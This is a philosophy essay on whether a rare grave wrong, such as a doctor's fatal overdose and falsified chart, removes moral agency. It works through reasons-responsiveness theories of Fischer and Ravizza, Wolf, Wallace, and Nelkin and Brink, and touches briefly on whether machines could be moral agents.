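# Whether occasional serious error undermines moral agency and responsiveness to reasons

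## What a moral agent is and what kinds of error are in question

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Ordinary human adults are moral agents, while infants and, on most accounts, other animals are not. Ordinary adults sometimes do grave wrong, and other people still treat them as moral agents afterwards by blaming them, arguing with them and expecting an apology. The philosophical questions are what entitles people to do this, and how seriously or often someone could fail and still be a moral agent. Some philosophers now also ask whether a machine that responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, errors included, might be a moral agent.

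Suppose a hospital doctor with twenty years of careful practice misreads a decimal point one night and gives a patient ten times the right dose, and the patient dies. Before morning she alters the chart and tells the family that his heart gave out. She never does anything like it before or after. The cover-up makes her blameworthy, and most people would say more so than the overdose did. It also makes her less trustworthy, so the hospital has good reason to audit her other charts, and the family has good reason to doubt whatever she tells them next. Her standing as a moral agent is a separate matter. A hospital may stop trusting a faulty infusion pump for much the same practical reasons, but nobody asks a pump to justify what it did. A disciplinary panel that asks the doctor why she lied assumes that she could see what was wrong with lying and could have told the truth.

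### Agents, moral reasons and moral agents

An agent is something that acts. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, points out that people and dogs both do things, whereas a tree grows leaves without performing any act. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, adds that an agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how it needs them to be, and the ability to step in when the two do not match. This standard is low enough that a robot vacuum cleaner meets it, though a thermometer does not.

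A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, builds this definition on T. M. Scanlon's account of reasons in general. You respond to a moral reason if you help a neighbour out of concern for her, but not if you help so that she will stop asking. Gudmunsen deliberately uses a broad definition, counting any consideration that plays a role in a plausible moral theory, whether or not that theory is true. This matters for questions about error because, if only the considerations picked out by the one correct theory counted, anyone with a mistaken moral outlook might never have responded to a moral reason, and it would be doubtful whether most people ever had.

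Definitions of a moral agent share a core but differ over what else to include. Gary Watson, whom Semler quotes, says a moral agent is able, to a significant extent, to handle moral matters "effectively and competently". *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) reproduces a longer list from Himma: a moral agent can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. Both definitions include some measure of success, and the doctor still meets them. Watson requires competence to a significant extent, and she has shown it for two decades. Himma requires the ability to apply moral rules in clear cases, and few cases are clearer than deceiving a bereaved family about a death one has caused. She knew the rule and that it applied, which is presumably why she altered the chart before anyone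 else could read it.

Christian List, as quoted by Gudmunsen, defines a moral agent as one that can judge its own choices right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond appropriately to those judgements. Read literally, this definition does not require the judgements to be accurate. Semler calls a moral agent "a genuine source of moral action", roughly a being that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. Gudmunsen requires both the capacity to respond adequately to moral reasons, which means to a wide enough range of them, and the capacity to be responsible for a wide enough range of actions.

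The serious disagreement is over responsibility. For List, moral agency requires only responsiveness to moral reasons, while responsibility also requires that the agent be well informed and in control of what it does. A being could therefore be a moral agent without ever being fit to bear responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders also separate agency from responsibility, and are willing to call some artificial systems sources of evil without blaming them. Behdadi and Munthe describe a drawback of such views: moral agents are normally responsible for the wrong they do, but if agency does not bring responsibility, there can be wrongdoing for which neither the machine nor its maker is responsible.

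Gudmunsen keeps responsibility in the definition. He argues that people ordinarily understand moral agency that way, and that how we treat an agent depends largely on whether it can be responsible. He also worries that an unusually weak definition would make it too easy to show that machines qualify. He thinks his definition is closer to List's than it looks, because an agent can know things, and one that can respond to moral reasons can probably control what it does. He ultimately includes responsibility by stipulation, which seems reasonable. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, notes that philosophers use the term more or less strictly, and that on the strictest, Kantian use even psychopaths and rational egoists are at best quasi-moral agents. The doctor's case is about blame, so it calls for the sense that includes the capacity to be responsible. Anyone who claims that a machine is a moral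 agent should say which sense they mean, since List's is much easier to satisfy.

Philosophers also dispute whether a moral agent must be conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience. Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments that it must. One is that competent moral decisions require felt compassion and emotion, and the other is that praise and blame lose their point if the recipient feels no pride or shame. Semler replies that a being could have each of the four capacities moral agency needs (intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) without feeling anything. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters morally that someone is one. Her opponents answer that such a person has at least felt something, and that this understanding requires some first-hand experience of pain and pleasure. Semler concedes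 that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that defenders of theories that base responsibility on emotion will resist it. Her more modest claim, that she has shifted the burden of proof, is well supported.

### Capacities, excuses and exemptions

All five of these definitions concern what a being can do, and Gudmunsen gives two cases to show why they must. In the first, a wily agent sees moral reasons perfectly well but refuses to act on any of them. She is still a moral agent, because otherwise anyone could opt out of morality by ignoring it. In the second, someone would act on moral reasons, but her captors have tied her up. She is also still a moral agent, although she cannot currently act on any moral reason. Gudmunsen concludes that moral agency is a "resilient" status, which a person does not gain or lose from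 one minute to the next depending on how well they act. Children acquire it at some point, and adults can lose it through dementia, coma, brain damage or some kinds of brainwashing.

Responsibility has the same two levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, certain powers and capacities make someone a responsible person in general, meaning that she can be responsible for particular things. Whether she is responsible for a given act also depends on how the act arose from those powers. A moral agent must therefore be able to be responsible, but need not be responsible for any particular thing. Gudmunsen gives the example of Prometheus, who is a moral agent even though he is chained to a rock and cannot act.

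Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, distinguished two kinds of plea that people offer on behalf of someone who has injured another. Some are about the injury and others are about the person, and Watson later called the first kind excuses and the second exemptions. Someone who offers an excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", still treats the person as a fully responsible agent and denies only that this injury showed the malice or disregard that resentment responds to. The Open University's course notes on Strawson describe an excuse as letting off the action but not the agent. Someone who offers an exemption, such as "He's only a child", invites us to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we manage, treat or train a person and no longer resent him or reason with him. Holton, in *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes on Watson, describes the exempt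 person as "scarcely an agent".

The doctor can plead at least a partial excuse for the overdose, since she misread the chart, but the overdose was still wrong. On the account in *What Is an Excuse* (2018), an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to the people it harms, even if the wrongdoer had no ill will, and excuses raise a separate question about fairness to the wrongdoer. The doctor has no such excuse for the cover-up, because she knew what she was doing and nobody forced her.

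Her friends might say instead that she wasn't herself that night. Strawson treats this plea as a minor subgroup of the exemptions, in which abnormal strain may temporarily make our usual reactions to a person out of place. It is the plea that comes closest to letting a single bad act affect a person's standing, because people use it precisely when the act is out of character. But the strain is what exempts her. If she had told an equally bad lie without being exhausted and panicked, the plea would fail. Even when it succeeds, it exempts her only while the strain lasts.

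R. Jay Wallace argues that incapacity exempts people from blame because blame works as a kind of sanction, and it is unfair to sanction someone who was unable to recognise a demand or to meet it. Who belongs in the exempt class is more contested than Strawson's examples suggest. One of them is "a hopeless schizophrenic", which seems to treat a diagnosis as enough to exempt someone. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2025), a conference paper, challenges the assumption behind such lists that neurotypical adults are the only responsible beings or the standard by which to recognise them. This objection has force against inferring incapacity from a category, but it leaves room for the narrower idea that a person is exempt when she in fact lacks the relevant abilities, with a diagnosis as evidence at most.

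Blame for a grave wrong therefore presupposes that the wrongdoer is a moral agent. On Strawson's account, resentment expresses a demand for goodwill or regard, and to blame the doctor for lying is to hold that this demand applied to her when she lied. If the lie showed that she was not a moral agent, she would be exempt from blame, and people would have a better defence the worse they acted. Watson raised a version of this problem for Strawson. According to *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998), he first developed Strawson's theory so that blame becomes a form of moral address to the wrongdoer, and then argued that the theory would have to treat extreme evil as its own excuse. The problem is hard to resolve for extremely evil people, but it would be absurd to exempt someone like the doctor because she lied.

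The act cannot remove her standing only from that moment on, either. If it did, she would be to blame for the first falsified chart but blameless if she falsified another the following week, although nothing in what she could see or do had changed. Still, these points concern what we assume when we blame someone, and those assumptions could be false. A sceptic could accept all of these points and say that we blame grave wrongdoers out of habit. Answering the sceptic requires looking at the errors themselves and at what they show about a person's abilities.

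### Kinds of serious error

Errors that look alike from outside can have different sources. Gudmunsen borrows a distinction from Herman Veluwenkamp, who imagines a woman taking an umbrella to work. She may be wrong about the weather or about whether rain is a reason to bring an umbrella. Moral errors divide in the same way, into mistakes about the facts and mistakes about what the facts give one reason to do. Some wrongdoing, however, involves no mistake. The table uses variations of the doctor's story to illustrate five sources.

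| Source of the error | The doctor's case | Usual bearing on blame |
|---|---|---|
| False factual belief | She misreads the decimal point and believes the dose is safe | Excuses her, unless she should have checked |
| Moral ignorance | Her training has taught her that families have no claim to the truth about a death | Philosophers disagree, above all where the ignorance is not her fault |
| Misjudgement | She sees that she owes the family the truth, but gives too much weight to protecting the ward's reputation | Lessens blame if the question was hard |
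| Weakness | She concludes that she must tell them, and fear stops her | Leaves her to blame, perhaps less so under great pressure |
| Ill will | She despises the family, or does not care what they go through | Leaves her fully to blame |

A false factual belief is very weak evidence about a person's moral agency, even when the result is terrible. Semler describes a person who knows that causing pain counts against an act but has trouble reading pain in people's faces. He can respond to moral reasons but lacks information. Weakness is also poor evidence against the ability to recognise moral reasons, since the weak person has recognised them, though it raises a question about her ability to act on them. Moral ignorance is harder to interpret, because a fully able person may have failed to learn something or a person may be unable to see reasons of that type, and we can rarely tell which from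 one act. Ill will is similarly ambiguous, because a person may understand what others are due and not care, or may never have understood it.

How often someone errs, how badly, and in what pattern are also separate matters, though ordinary talk of "serious failure" tends not to distinguish them. A clerk who pads his expenses every month errs often but not very badly. The doctor makes a single grave error. A judge who is scrupulous with everyone except defendants from one minority may err no more often than his colleagues, but his errors all affect that minority.

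Of the three, gravity is the worst guide to a person's capacities, because it depends partly on luck. With a milder drug, the same slip of the decimal point would have done no harm, though the doctor's eyesight and conscience would have been no different. Frequency is better evidence, but it is ambiguous, since someone may lie every day because he cannot help it or because he gains from it. Pattern is the best evidence. If a person's failures cluster around one type of moral reason, and continue after the temptation is gone and somebody has pointed them out, it becomes plausible that there is something he cannot see. The occasional serious errors in question here are rare, grave and without such a pattern.

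### The central argument

The case for saying that the doctor remains a moral agent can now be set out in steps.

1. Whether a being is a moral agent depends on whether it has certain capacities: to recognise moral reasons, to act on them, and to be responsible for what it does.
2. Failing to use a capacity on one occasion, or on a few, neither destroys the capacity nor shows that it was missing.
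3. An occasional serious error is a failure of that kind.
4. So occasional serious error does not by itself remove moral agency, or show that it was never there.

The words "by itself" limit the conclusion. A brain tumour might lead a person to do something dreadful and also destroy her ability to respond to moral reasons. The tumour, rather than the dreadful act, would then explain why she was no longer a moral agent.

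Premise 1 does not specify how much capacity is enough. Someone may respond to only a few moral reasons, and below some threshold that is not moral agency. It also does not specify whether the capacity must be found in the person as a whole or, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold, in the process that actually produced the act. And because it requires both responsiveness and the capacity to be responsible, a being could meet one requirement and fail the other. A machine that tracked moral reasons only by repeating what people had already decided might be an example.

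The problem with premise 2 is the idea of an unused capacity. A pianist who misplays a passage can still play it, and we know this because she plays it on other days. But suppose the doctor was so frightened that night that she could not have told the truth. Her honesty on calmer nights would then show that she has a general ability to be honest, but it is not obvious that this is enough to make her answerable for what she did that night.

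Premise 3 depends more than the other premises on facts about particular people. It holds for the doctor as described. It is doubtful for the judge who errs about one class of defendants, and even more doubtful for someone who has never been moved by an appeal to another person's suffering. Their errors may result from a missing capacity, in which case the argument does not cover them.

The argument also only defends a status as a moral agent that we already have grounds to attribute. We have ample grounds in the doctor's case, since she told families the truth for twenty years and took trouble to hide the one occasion when she did not. If someone showed that a machine makes grave moral errors no more often than people do, then, by parity with the human case, those errors would not count against its being a moral agent. We would still need separate evidence that it has the capacities named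 in premise 1.

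## What it means to respond to reasons

Responding to a reason involves recognising it, which philosophers call receptivity, and choosing and acting on it, which they call reactivity. Nobody does either without fail, so anyone who bases responsibility on these abilities has to say how reliable they must be, and whether to look for them in the person or in the process that led her to act. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered both questions in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), and most later work on the subject starts from their answers, even when it rejects them.

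### Guidance control

Fischer distinguishes regulative control, the power to do something else, from guidance control, which a person has when he directs what he does in the light of reasons, whether or not he had any alternative. Many people assume that a wrongdoer is to blame only if he had regulative control. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, repeats an example of a driver who steers her car to the right, unaware that a fault prevents it from going any other way. She had no regulative control over the car's direction, but she guided it to the right. If she did so in order to hit a cyclist, it would be odd to excuse her because of the fault.

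The better-known argument comes from Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 began inventing cases in which a person acts freely although a hidden device leaves him no alternative. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) uses a version in which Jones is considering whether to cheat in an exam. Black, a neuroscientist, wants him to cheat and has secretly put a chip in his brain. If Jones shows any inclination to be honest, Black will use the chip to make him decide to cheat. Jones shows no such inclination and decides to cheat for his own reasons, so the chip does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as blameworthy as a cheat without a chip. Frankfurt explains, in a passage Fischer (2012) quotes at length in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, that we could remove Black from the story without changing what Jones did or why. If Black does not help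 to explain the act, he should not affect how we judge Jones for it.

Critics reply with a dilemma about the early sign Black needs of what Jones is going to decide, such as a raised eyebrow. If Jones's state of mind before the decision does not determine what he decides, he can still begin to choose honesty at the last moment, so he has an alternative, if a small one. If his state of mind does determine the decision, anyone who calls Jones responsible has assumed that people can be responsible for choices that earlier causes determined, which is the point in dispute. Fischer accepts determinism for the sake of the example but takes no view on whether determinism alone would deprive Jones of alternatives. He argues that determinism and Black's readiness to step in together deprive Jones of alternatives, and that Black's readiness plays no part in explaining why Jones cheated.

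This has not ended the dispute. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), Fischer says that he has no decisive argument against requiring regulative control, only considerations that might move a reasonable person. But a reader who is not persuaded by the exam case can still use most of the theory, since a wrongdoer who could have done otherwise would also need some ability to see why he should have.

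Fischer argues that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events that led to the act, not on whether the person had alternatives. A person has guidance control of an action when the mechanism that produces it is moderately responsive to reasons and is his own. The second condition concerns how he has come to see himself as an agent. A mechanism is the process that leads to an action. Williams gives two of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, "ordinary practical reasoning" and deliberation that involves an irresistible desire. One person can act from different mechanisms at different times, so he may be responsible for what he did on Monday but not for what he did under hypnosis on Tuesday.

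Frankfurt's cases are also the reason for attributing responsiveness to the mechanism and not to the person. Black's chip would have made Jones cheat even if an invigilator had been standing behind him, so Jones himself looks unresponsive to even the best reasons for honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism describes Fischer's solution. The chip did not produce the cheating, so we leave it out, hold fixed the deliberation that did, and ask where that deliberation would have led if the invigilator had been there. If it would have led Jones to put his notes away, then he cheated through a responsive process.

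Fischer argues that asking what would have happened in other situations is consistent with insisting that only the actual sequence matters, because those situations matter only in helping to describe a disposition that the mechanism actually has. Similarly, a glass on the shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

Carolina Sartorio has argued that this reply does not go far enough. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* recounts her example of two men who each shoot an enemy out of revenge. Frank would have held his fire if he had learned that his victim had five children to support, while Insensitive Frank would have fired anyway. Neither man learns of any children, and the same motives and states of mind lead both to shoot. If only the actual causes count, it is hard to see why Frank should be responsible and Insensitive Frank not. The problem is especially awkward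 for cases of serious error, because a wrongdoer's responsiveness to the reasons she ignores makes no visible difference at that moment.

Sartorio's own solution counts missing reasons as causes, so the absence of children helps cause Frank's shot but not Insensitive Frank's. But many things are absent whenever anyone acts, and it is not clear how to pick out the absences that count. The paper instead offers a solution based on David Lewis's view that we can explain an event by giving any information about its causal history. Learning that Frank would have stopped if children had been present tells us something about the kind of process that led him to shoot, even though no children were there. This seems enough to show that an unused capacity can be relevant to an act.

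### Three grades of responsiveness

A shoplifter sees a pair of headphones, wants them (though not overwhelmingly), knows that taking them would be wrong, and takes them. There are many possible situations in which he deliberates in the same way and has sufficient reason not to steal, meaning a reason good enough to settle what he should do. In some of them a guard is watching, in others the shop is about to go bankrupt, and in others the headphones belong to his sister. Fischer and Ravizza's three grades of responsiveness to reasons differ in what has to be true of him across these situations.

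- **Strong responsiveness:** in every one of them, he recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and does not steal.
- **Weak responsiveness:** in at least one of them, he recognises the reason and, because of it, does not steal.
- **Moderate responsiveness:** he recognises reasons across these situations in a regular and understandable pattern, which includes some moral reasons, and in at least one of them he acts on a reason he recognises.

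Strictly, each grade belongs to the mechanism and not to the man, but it is easier to talk about the man.

A shoplifter can fall short of strong responsiveness by missing the reason not to steal, by seeing it and choosing to steal anyway, or by choosing not to steal and then failing to stick to his choice. The man with the headphones sees that he ought to leave them alone but decides to take them, so he is not strongly responsive. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on autism and Fischer and Ravizza's theory, uses a similar shoplifter to show that strong responsiveness demands too much. He is plainly responsible for the theft, but he would not be if responsibility required strong responsiveness.

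Almost any wrongdoer would escape blame in the same way, because the situations the definition covers include the actual one. If a person had sufficient reason not to do what she did, and did it anyway, then the process behind her act failed to lead her to act on that reason in the situation she was in. She therefore fails the strong test just by doing wrong, and the doctor who falsified the chart would fail it however honest she had been until then. The only wrongdoers left to blame would be those who lacked sufficient reason to act differently, if there are any. Some philosophers think there are, because they doubt that moral reasons always outweigh a person's own interests. But a theory that held people responsible for wrongdoing only when they had no sufficient reason to avoid it would be perverse.

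The weak grade has the opposite fault. Suppose, as in the paper's example, that the shoplifter could resist stealing only if he noticed an angsty teenager in the café next door reading *Ham on Rye*, a novel by Charles Bukowski. He would take that as a reason not to steal, but the guard, the bankruptcy and his sister would not stop him. He is weakly responsive, since there is a situation in which he sees a reason and acts on it, but hardly anyone would hold him responsible on that basis.

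Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns, and requiring the agent to respond to more reasons does not solve it. Michael McKenna's *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005) illustrates this with a woman called Edwina and a man, Edward, who needs her help. It would be perverse if Edwina counted only his wearing a Yankees cap as a reason to help him. It would be no better if she also responded to his singing a Beatles song or smelling of garlic, because the things she counted as reasons would still have no sensible relation to one another.

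*Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the chapter in which Fischer and Ravizza (1998) introduce moderate reasons-responsiveness, sets a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. To be regularly receptive, a person must understand how reasons fit together and why one is stronger than another. If a shoplifter thinks that a £50 fine would be reason enough not to steal, he should think the same of a £500 fine, unless he has an explanation that another person could follow.

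The test is an imaginary interview in which a third party asks the person about actual and hypothetical situations. His answers must form a pattern that makes sense given his own preferences, values and beliefs. The pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality, so a deluded person does not pass merely because his delusions are consistent. But someone can pass while being wrong about many things. For instance, the doctor's misreading of the decimal point is no reason to think she would have given strange answers about whether patients' deaths matter.

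The interview may overestimate how responsive a person is to reasons, because the interviewer spells out the possibilities. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reviews experiments on counterfactual thinking in autistic children. In one, by Peterson and Bowler, the children did as well as controls when asked outright what would have been the case if some event had not happened. But only 44 per cent of the autistic children who answered correctly also passed a test in which they had to work out for themselves that a character held a false belief, compared with 76 per cent of the comparison group. One explanation is that they reasoned well about possibilities that someone else had stated but had more trouble generating them. These are group averages, and they do not show that any particular person is less responsible for anything. They do suggest that a person could give an interviewer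 excellent answers about reasons that would never have occurred to him in the shop.

Fischer and Ravizza also require some of the reasons in the pattern to be moral. Without this condition, a clever creature that understood only rewards and punishments could pass the interview. The condition is modest, since the agent need not recognize most moral reasons.

The ordinary shoplifter passes the test. He could tell an interviewer that stealing harms the owner, that stealing from a struggling shop is worse than stealing from a rich one, and that an emergency might justify it. He would also have put the headphones back if the guard had looked his way, so he reacts to at least one sufficient reason. The Bukowski shoplifter also reacts to one, but he fails the receptivity requirement, because nobody could make sense of a man who treats a stranger's choice of novel as a reason to be honest but doesn't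 see the shop's bankruptcy as one.

### Whether reactivity is all of a piece

If recognizing one strange reason is not enough for receptivity, it is not obvious why acting on a single reason should be enough for reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza reply that reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, they claim, it can react to any of them. They don't claim this about receptivity, because recognizing reasons takes what they call "cognitive power", which a person may have for some reasons and lack for others, as someone may hear low notes but not high ones. Acting on a reason takes "executive power", which they regard as one general ability. On this view, a man who can leave the shop empty-handed because a guard is watching could also do so out of consideration for the owner.

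The theory's tolerance of serious error depends heavily on this claim. If the claim is true and a person sees what morality requires of her but fails to do it ninety-nine times in a hundred, her one success shows that she had the power to do it every time. Even a merely possible success would show this. Suppose the doctor had never told a family about a fatal mistake of her own. If the same process of deliberation would have led her to tell the truth with a colleague in the room, she had the executive power to tell it when she was alone. If the claim is false, one such case shows much less, and we would have to ask which reasons she can act on, how often and with how much difficulty.

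Alfred Mele's best-known counterexample is Fred, an agoraphobic whose fear is so powerful that he has not left his house in ten years. As Fischer summarises the case, Fred would go out if there were a raging fire, so his fear is strong but not literally irresistible. Suppose he has promised to sit with a dying neighbour, and he stays at home even though he understands perfectly well why he should go. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, he is receptive to the reason, and he is reactive because he would leave in a fire, so he is responsible for staying in. Mele thinks this verdict is wrong, and it is hard to disagree. Fred's ability to leave when he would otherwise burn to death is very little evidence that he could have left for his neighbour.

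A defender might say that the fire triggers a different mechanism. Fred normally stays indoors because he deliberates under agoraphobia, but he would flee a burning house out of plain terror, so his fleeing is not evidence about the process that led him to break his promise. This reply would give the right answer about Fred, but relying on it is risky because the same move is available in almost any case. We could equally say that the sight of a guard replaces the shoplifter's deliberation with fear of arrest, which would make him unresponsive whenever no guard is there. The theory gives us no way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another, and we would need one to use the reply for Fred but not for the shoplifter.

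McKenna criticises the theory on grounds he describes as similar to Mele's. Weak responsiveness was too weak because it allowed strange patterns, and moderate responsiveness rules them out only in how an agent recognises reasons, so her reactions to those reasons can still be strange. Suppose Edwina understands every good reason to help Edward, but only his wearing the Yankees cap could ever get her to do it. She passes the interview, and she reacts to a reason in one possible situation. Yet on an ordinary day, when he is bareheaded, she seems no more able to help him than someone who could not see why she should. McKenna suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could make the reactivity condition strong enough to exclude such cases but still weaker than the receptivity condition, which would preserve the asymmetry. He also reports Mele's warning that it will be hard to say how much weaker it should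 be.

Fischer replies that Mele's cases are difficult and that a theory that handles clear cases well may give uncomfortable results in borderline cases. He also notes that calling Fred responsible is not the same as blaming him. But he says he would be open to a stronger condition based on what he calls "spheres of responsiveness". Reacting only to an extreme threat such as a fire would put Fred in an outer sphere, which might not be enough for responsibility. Fischer does not try to say where the boundary lies.

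In a footnote he adds that the spheres are consistent with the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, because someone who can react to any reason may still have great difficulty doing so in a particular context. This is true, but the claim was supposed to let us infer, from one possible reaction, that a person had all the executive power that responsibility requires. If great difficulty can defeat responsibility, we can no longer infer this, and we have to know how hard it would have been to act on the reason that was actually present.

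The claim has a further problem, which arises even in people with no phobia. The shoplifter's restraint when the guard is watching shows that he can act on a threat to himself, but not that concern for the owner could ever move him, even though he recognises it as a reason. Fischer and Ravizza require him to recognise some moral reasons, but they do not require that there be any possible situation in which he would act on one. This may be acceptable if the question is whether his body obeys his decisions, but it is harder to accept in an account of moral agency, which consists in being able to act on moral reasons.

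None of this does much to help the doctor, or to count against her being a moral agent. For twenty years she told families the truth, presumably mostly because they were owed it and not because somebody was watching. She would satisfy a reactivity condition far stricter than the one Fischer and Ravizza proposed. The people a stricter condition would reclassify are those who act well only under extreme pressure, and they err more than occasionally. It is less certain whether the doctor's frightened deliberation at three in the morning was the same process as the one behind her twenty years of honesty, and whether fear made the truth so hard to tell that her case is closer to Fred's than to the shoplifter's.

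### Rival accounts

In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf requires more than a comprehensible pattern of reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), reviewing the book in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, report her view that the freedom responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, or to act "in accordance with the True and the Good". But Wolf allows that there may be several right courses of action, and she asks only that people appreciate the reasons well enough for the purposes for which we hold them responsible.

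On Wolf's view, the ordinary shoplifter is responsible if he could have left the headphones where they were for the reason that stealing is wrong. Being able to leave them because of the guard would not be enough, so Wolf's condition avoids the problem of the man who responds only to threats. The Bukowski shoplifter is not responsible, and Wolf thinks the same is true of someone whose upbringing has left him unable to appreciate the relevant reasons at all.

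Wolf's view is unusual because it treats praise and blame asymmetrically. A person who does the right thing for the right reasons deserves credit even if she could not have done anything else, but a person who does wrong is to blame only if she could have done right. The doctor would therefore deserve praise for her years of honesty even if lying had been unthinkable to her, but she is to blame for the cover-up only if she was able to tell the truth that night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf means a psychological ability, which she thinks a person could have even if physical laws determine every event. A single grave failure therefore does not threaten the doctor's general standing, but her good record does not settle whether she is to blame for that failure.

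Fischer and Ravizza argue that the asymmetry is false, and the exam case suggests why one might agree. Black's chip made it impossible for Jones to do the right thing, but Jones knew nothing about it, so the chip seems a poor reason not to blame him. Williams worries instead that if people are less responsible the less able they are to act well, the worst and most frequent wrongdoers will tend to be the least responsible, even though we most need to hold them responsible. He adds that it is hard to tell when someone is really unable to appreciate a reason. A committed racist may be unmoved by one argument for equality but still respond to an appeal to fairness or to the sight of somebody suffering.

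A single failure counts less against someone's moral agency on Wallace's theory than on the others. He holds that people are exempt from responsibility if they lack the power of reflective self-control, and he stresses that this power is general. Williams explains that most adults sometimes fail to judge or act as morality requires, but we can still credit them with the power so long as they regularly act well. The ordinary shoplifter has it. A kleptomaniac who takes the same headphones may not be responsible for taking them, because a compulsion has impaired his control. The doctor has the general power and no excuse, so she is still a moral agent after the cover-up and is to blame for it.

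Critics object that a general power is not enough if the person could not use it on the occasion, as the doctor perhaps could not that night. Wallace answers that what we ordinarily mean by being able to do something difficult, such as lifting a heavy weight or speaking a second language, has little to do with whether earlier causes determined the outcome. Williams finds this only partly satisfying. He argues that lack of effort is not usually why bad people fail to be good, and that if we thought of morality as a kind of muscle, we would have to conclude that some people's muscles are weaker, which would again make it unfair to blame them. Wallace's account gives the right answer in ordinary cases, but it assumes the notion that most needs explaining. As Williams points out, Wallace himself admits that he "largely takes for granted the notion of a general power".

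Wolf and Wallace both attribute the relevant ability to the person, and some philosophers who accept much of Fischer and Ravizza's approach think Fischer and Ravizza should have done the same. Williams objects that describing someone's reasoning as a mechanism at work turns something she does into something that happens in her. Fischer denies that he meant the word so literally. A more practical objection, which Williams traces to McKenna and to Neil Levy, is that nobody has explained how to decide when the same mechanism is operating. If we describe the process behind the cover-up as ordinary deliberation, it was responsive, because ordinary deliberation usually led the doctor to be honest. If we describe it as deliberation in a panic about losing her career, it may have been quite unresponsive. Whether the theory counts the process behind the lie as responsive then depends on how we describe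 that process.

McKenna later defended an agent-based account, on which the person must be responsive to reasons. This account faces the problem that led Fischer to focus on mechanisms instead, because with Black's chip in his head, Jones would have cheated whatever reasons he had. An agent-based theorist can reply that Jones is like Gudmunsen's bound captive, and that he keeps his capacity for honesty while Black stands ready to stop him from using it. Philosophers who reject Frankfurt's verdict have less need of this reply. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* counts Dana Nelkin among them.

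Nelkin and David Brink give another agent-based account in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013). They argue that it is fair to blame someone only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. She had that opportunity only if she was competent to recognise reasons and act on them, and her situation left her reasonably free to do so. Someone with a gun held to her head would not be reasonably free. They reject the asymmetry between receptivity and reactivity, and think that a person who would act on her judgement in only one possible situation is not competent to govern herself by it. Fred is therefore not to blame for staying at home, or is much less to blame than he would be without his phobia. The ordinary shoplifter is still to blame if he can usually resist temptation when he sees good reason to.

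The choice between these kinds of account matters when judging someone who errs gravely but rarely. If responsiveness belongs to the person, the doctor's twenty years of honesty are direct evidence that she had the relevant capacity when she altered the chart, and the remaining question is whether anything interfered with it that night. If responsiveness belongs to the mechanism, those years are evidence about the cover-up only to the extent that the same process produced both her honesty and the cover-up.

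## How an agent can have a capacity and fail to use it

The doctor's twenty years of honesty are good evidence that she was able to tell families the truth, but her lie looks like some evidence that on one night she was not. One way to remove the conflict is to argue that moral norms bind only beings that can violate them. If so, any moral agent can make a serious error, and we should not be surprised when one does. This is partly right, but it does not explain why someone who was able to do the right thing failed to do it, which philosophers have found much harder to explain.

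### Why norms require the possibility of error

Principles that tell people what to do have to leave room for failure, a requirement philosophers call the error constraint. Principles that describe what happens are different. If an apple fell faster than a physicist's formula allows, the formula would be false, but the traffic laws still apply when an American motorist breaks them by driving on the left. Fix uses a similar contrast in *The Error Condition* to separate the two kinds of principle.

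Many writers on practical reason take for granted that norms apply only to agents who can violate them, but Christine Korsgaard, who derives the standards for action from what it is to be an agent, has argued for this constraint. Fix quotes her claim that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong". On her view, we address imperatives to beings who may or may not follow them. If somebody took the necessary means to her ends as automatically as a stone falls, it would be pointless to tell her to take them and odd to praise her for following the rule. Korsgaard gives undramatic examples of going wrong, such as someone who is too depressed to move, is paralysed by terror, or cannot face doing what she must because it will hurt.

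How strong the constraint is depends on who must be able to go wrong, and in what way. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes several readings. The rule that doctors must give safe doses can illustrate them. On his logical reading, the rule applies to a doctor only if some kind of act would break it, such as giving ten times the right dose, even if she could never do this herself. The imperatival readings add that she must be able to do it. On the weak version, it is enough that she could do it through any kind of error, including misreading a decimal point. On the strong version, she must be able to make an error that is itself practical, such as knowing the right dose and still giving the wrong one, whether because her hand slips or because she does not care.

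Lavin rejects the strong reading on the grounds that a perfectly good will is possible. Suppose a woman has trained herself so well that she always does the right thing, and not by luck. She might have turned out differently, so her goodness is an achievement. It would be strange if honesty stopped being required of her once she became incapable of lying. Korsgaard would say that reason guides even this woman only if she can resist it. But nothing in her description seems to require that ability. She sees what honesty requires and is honest because of it, which is what people ordinarily mean by guidance.

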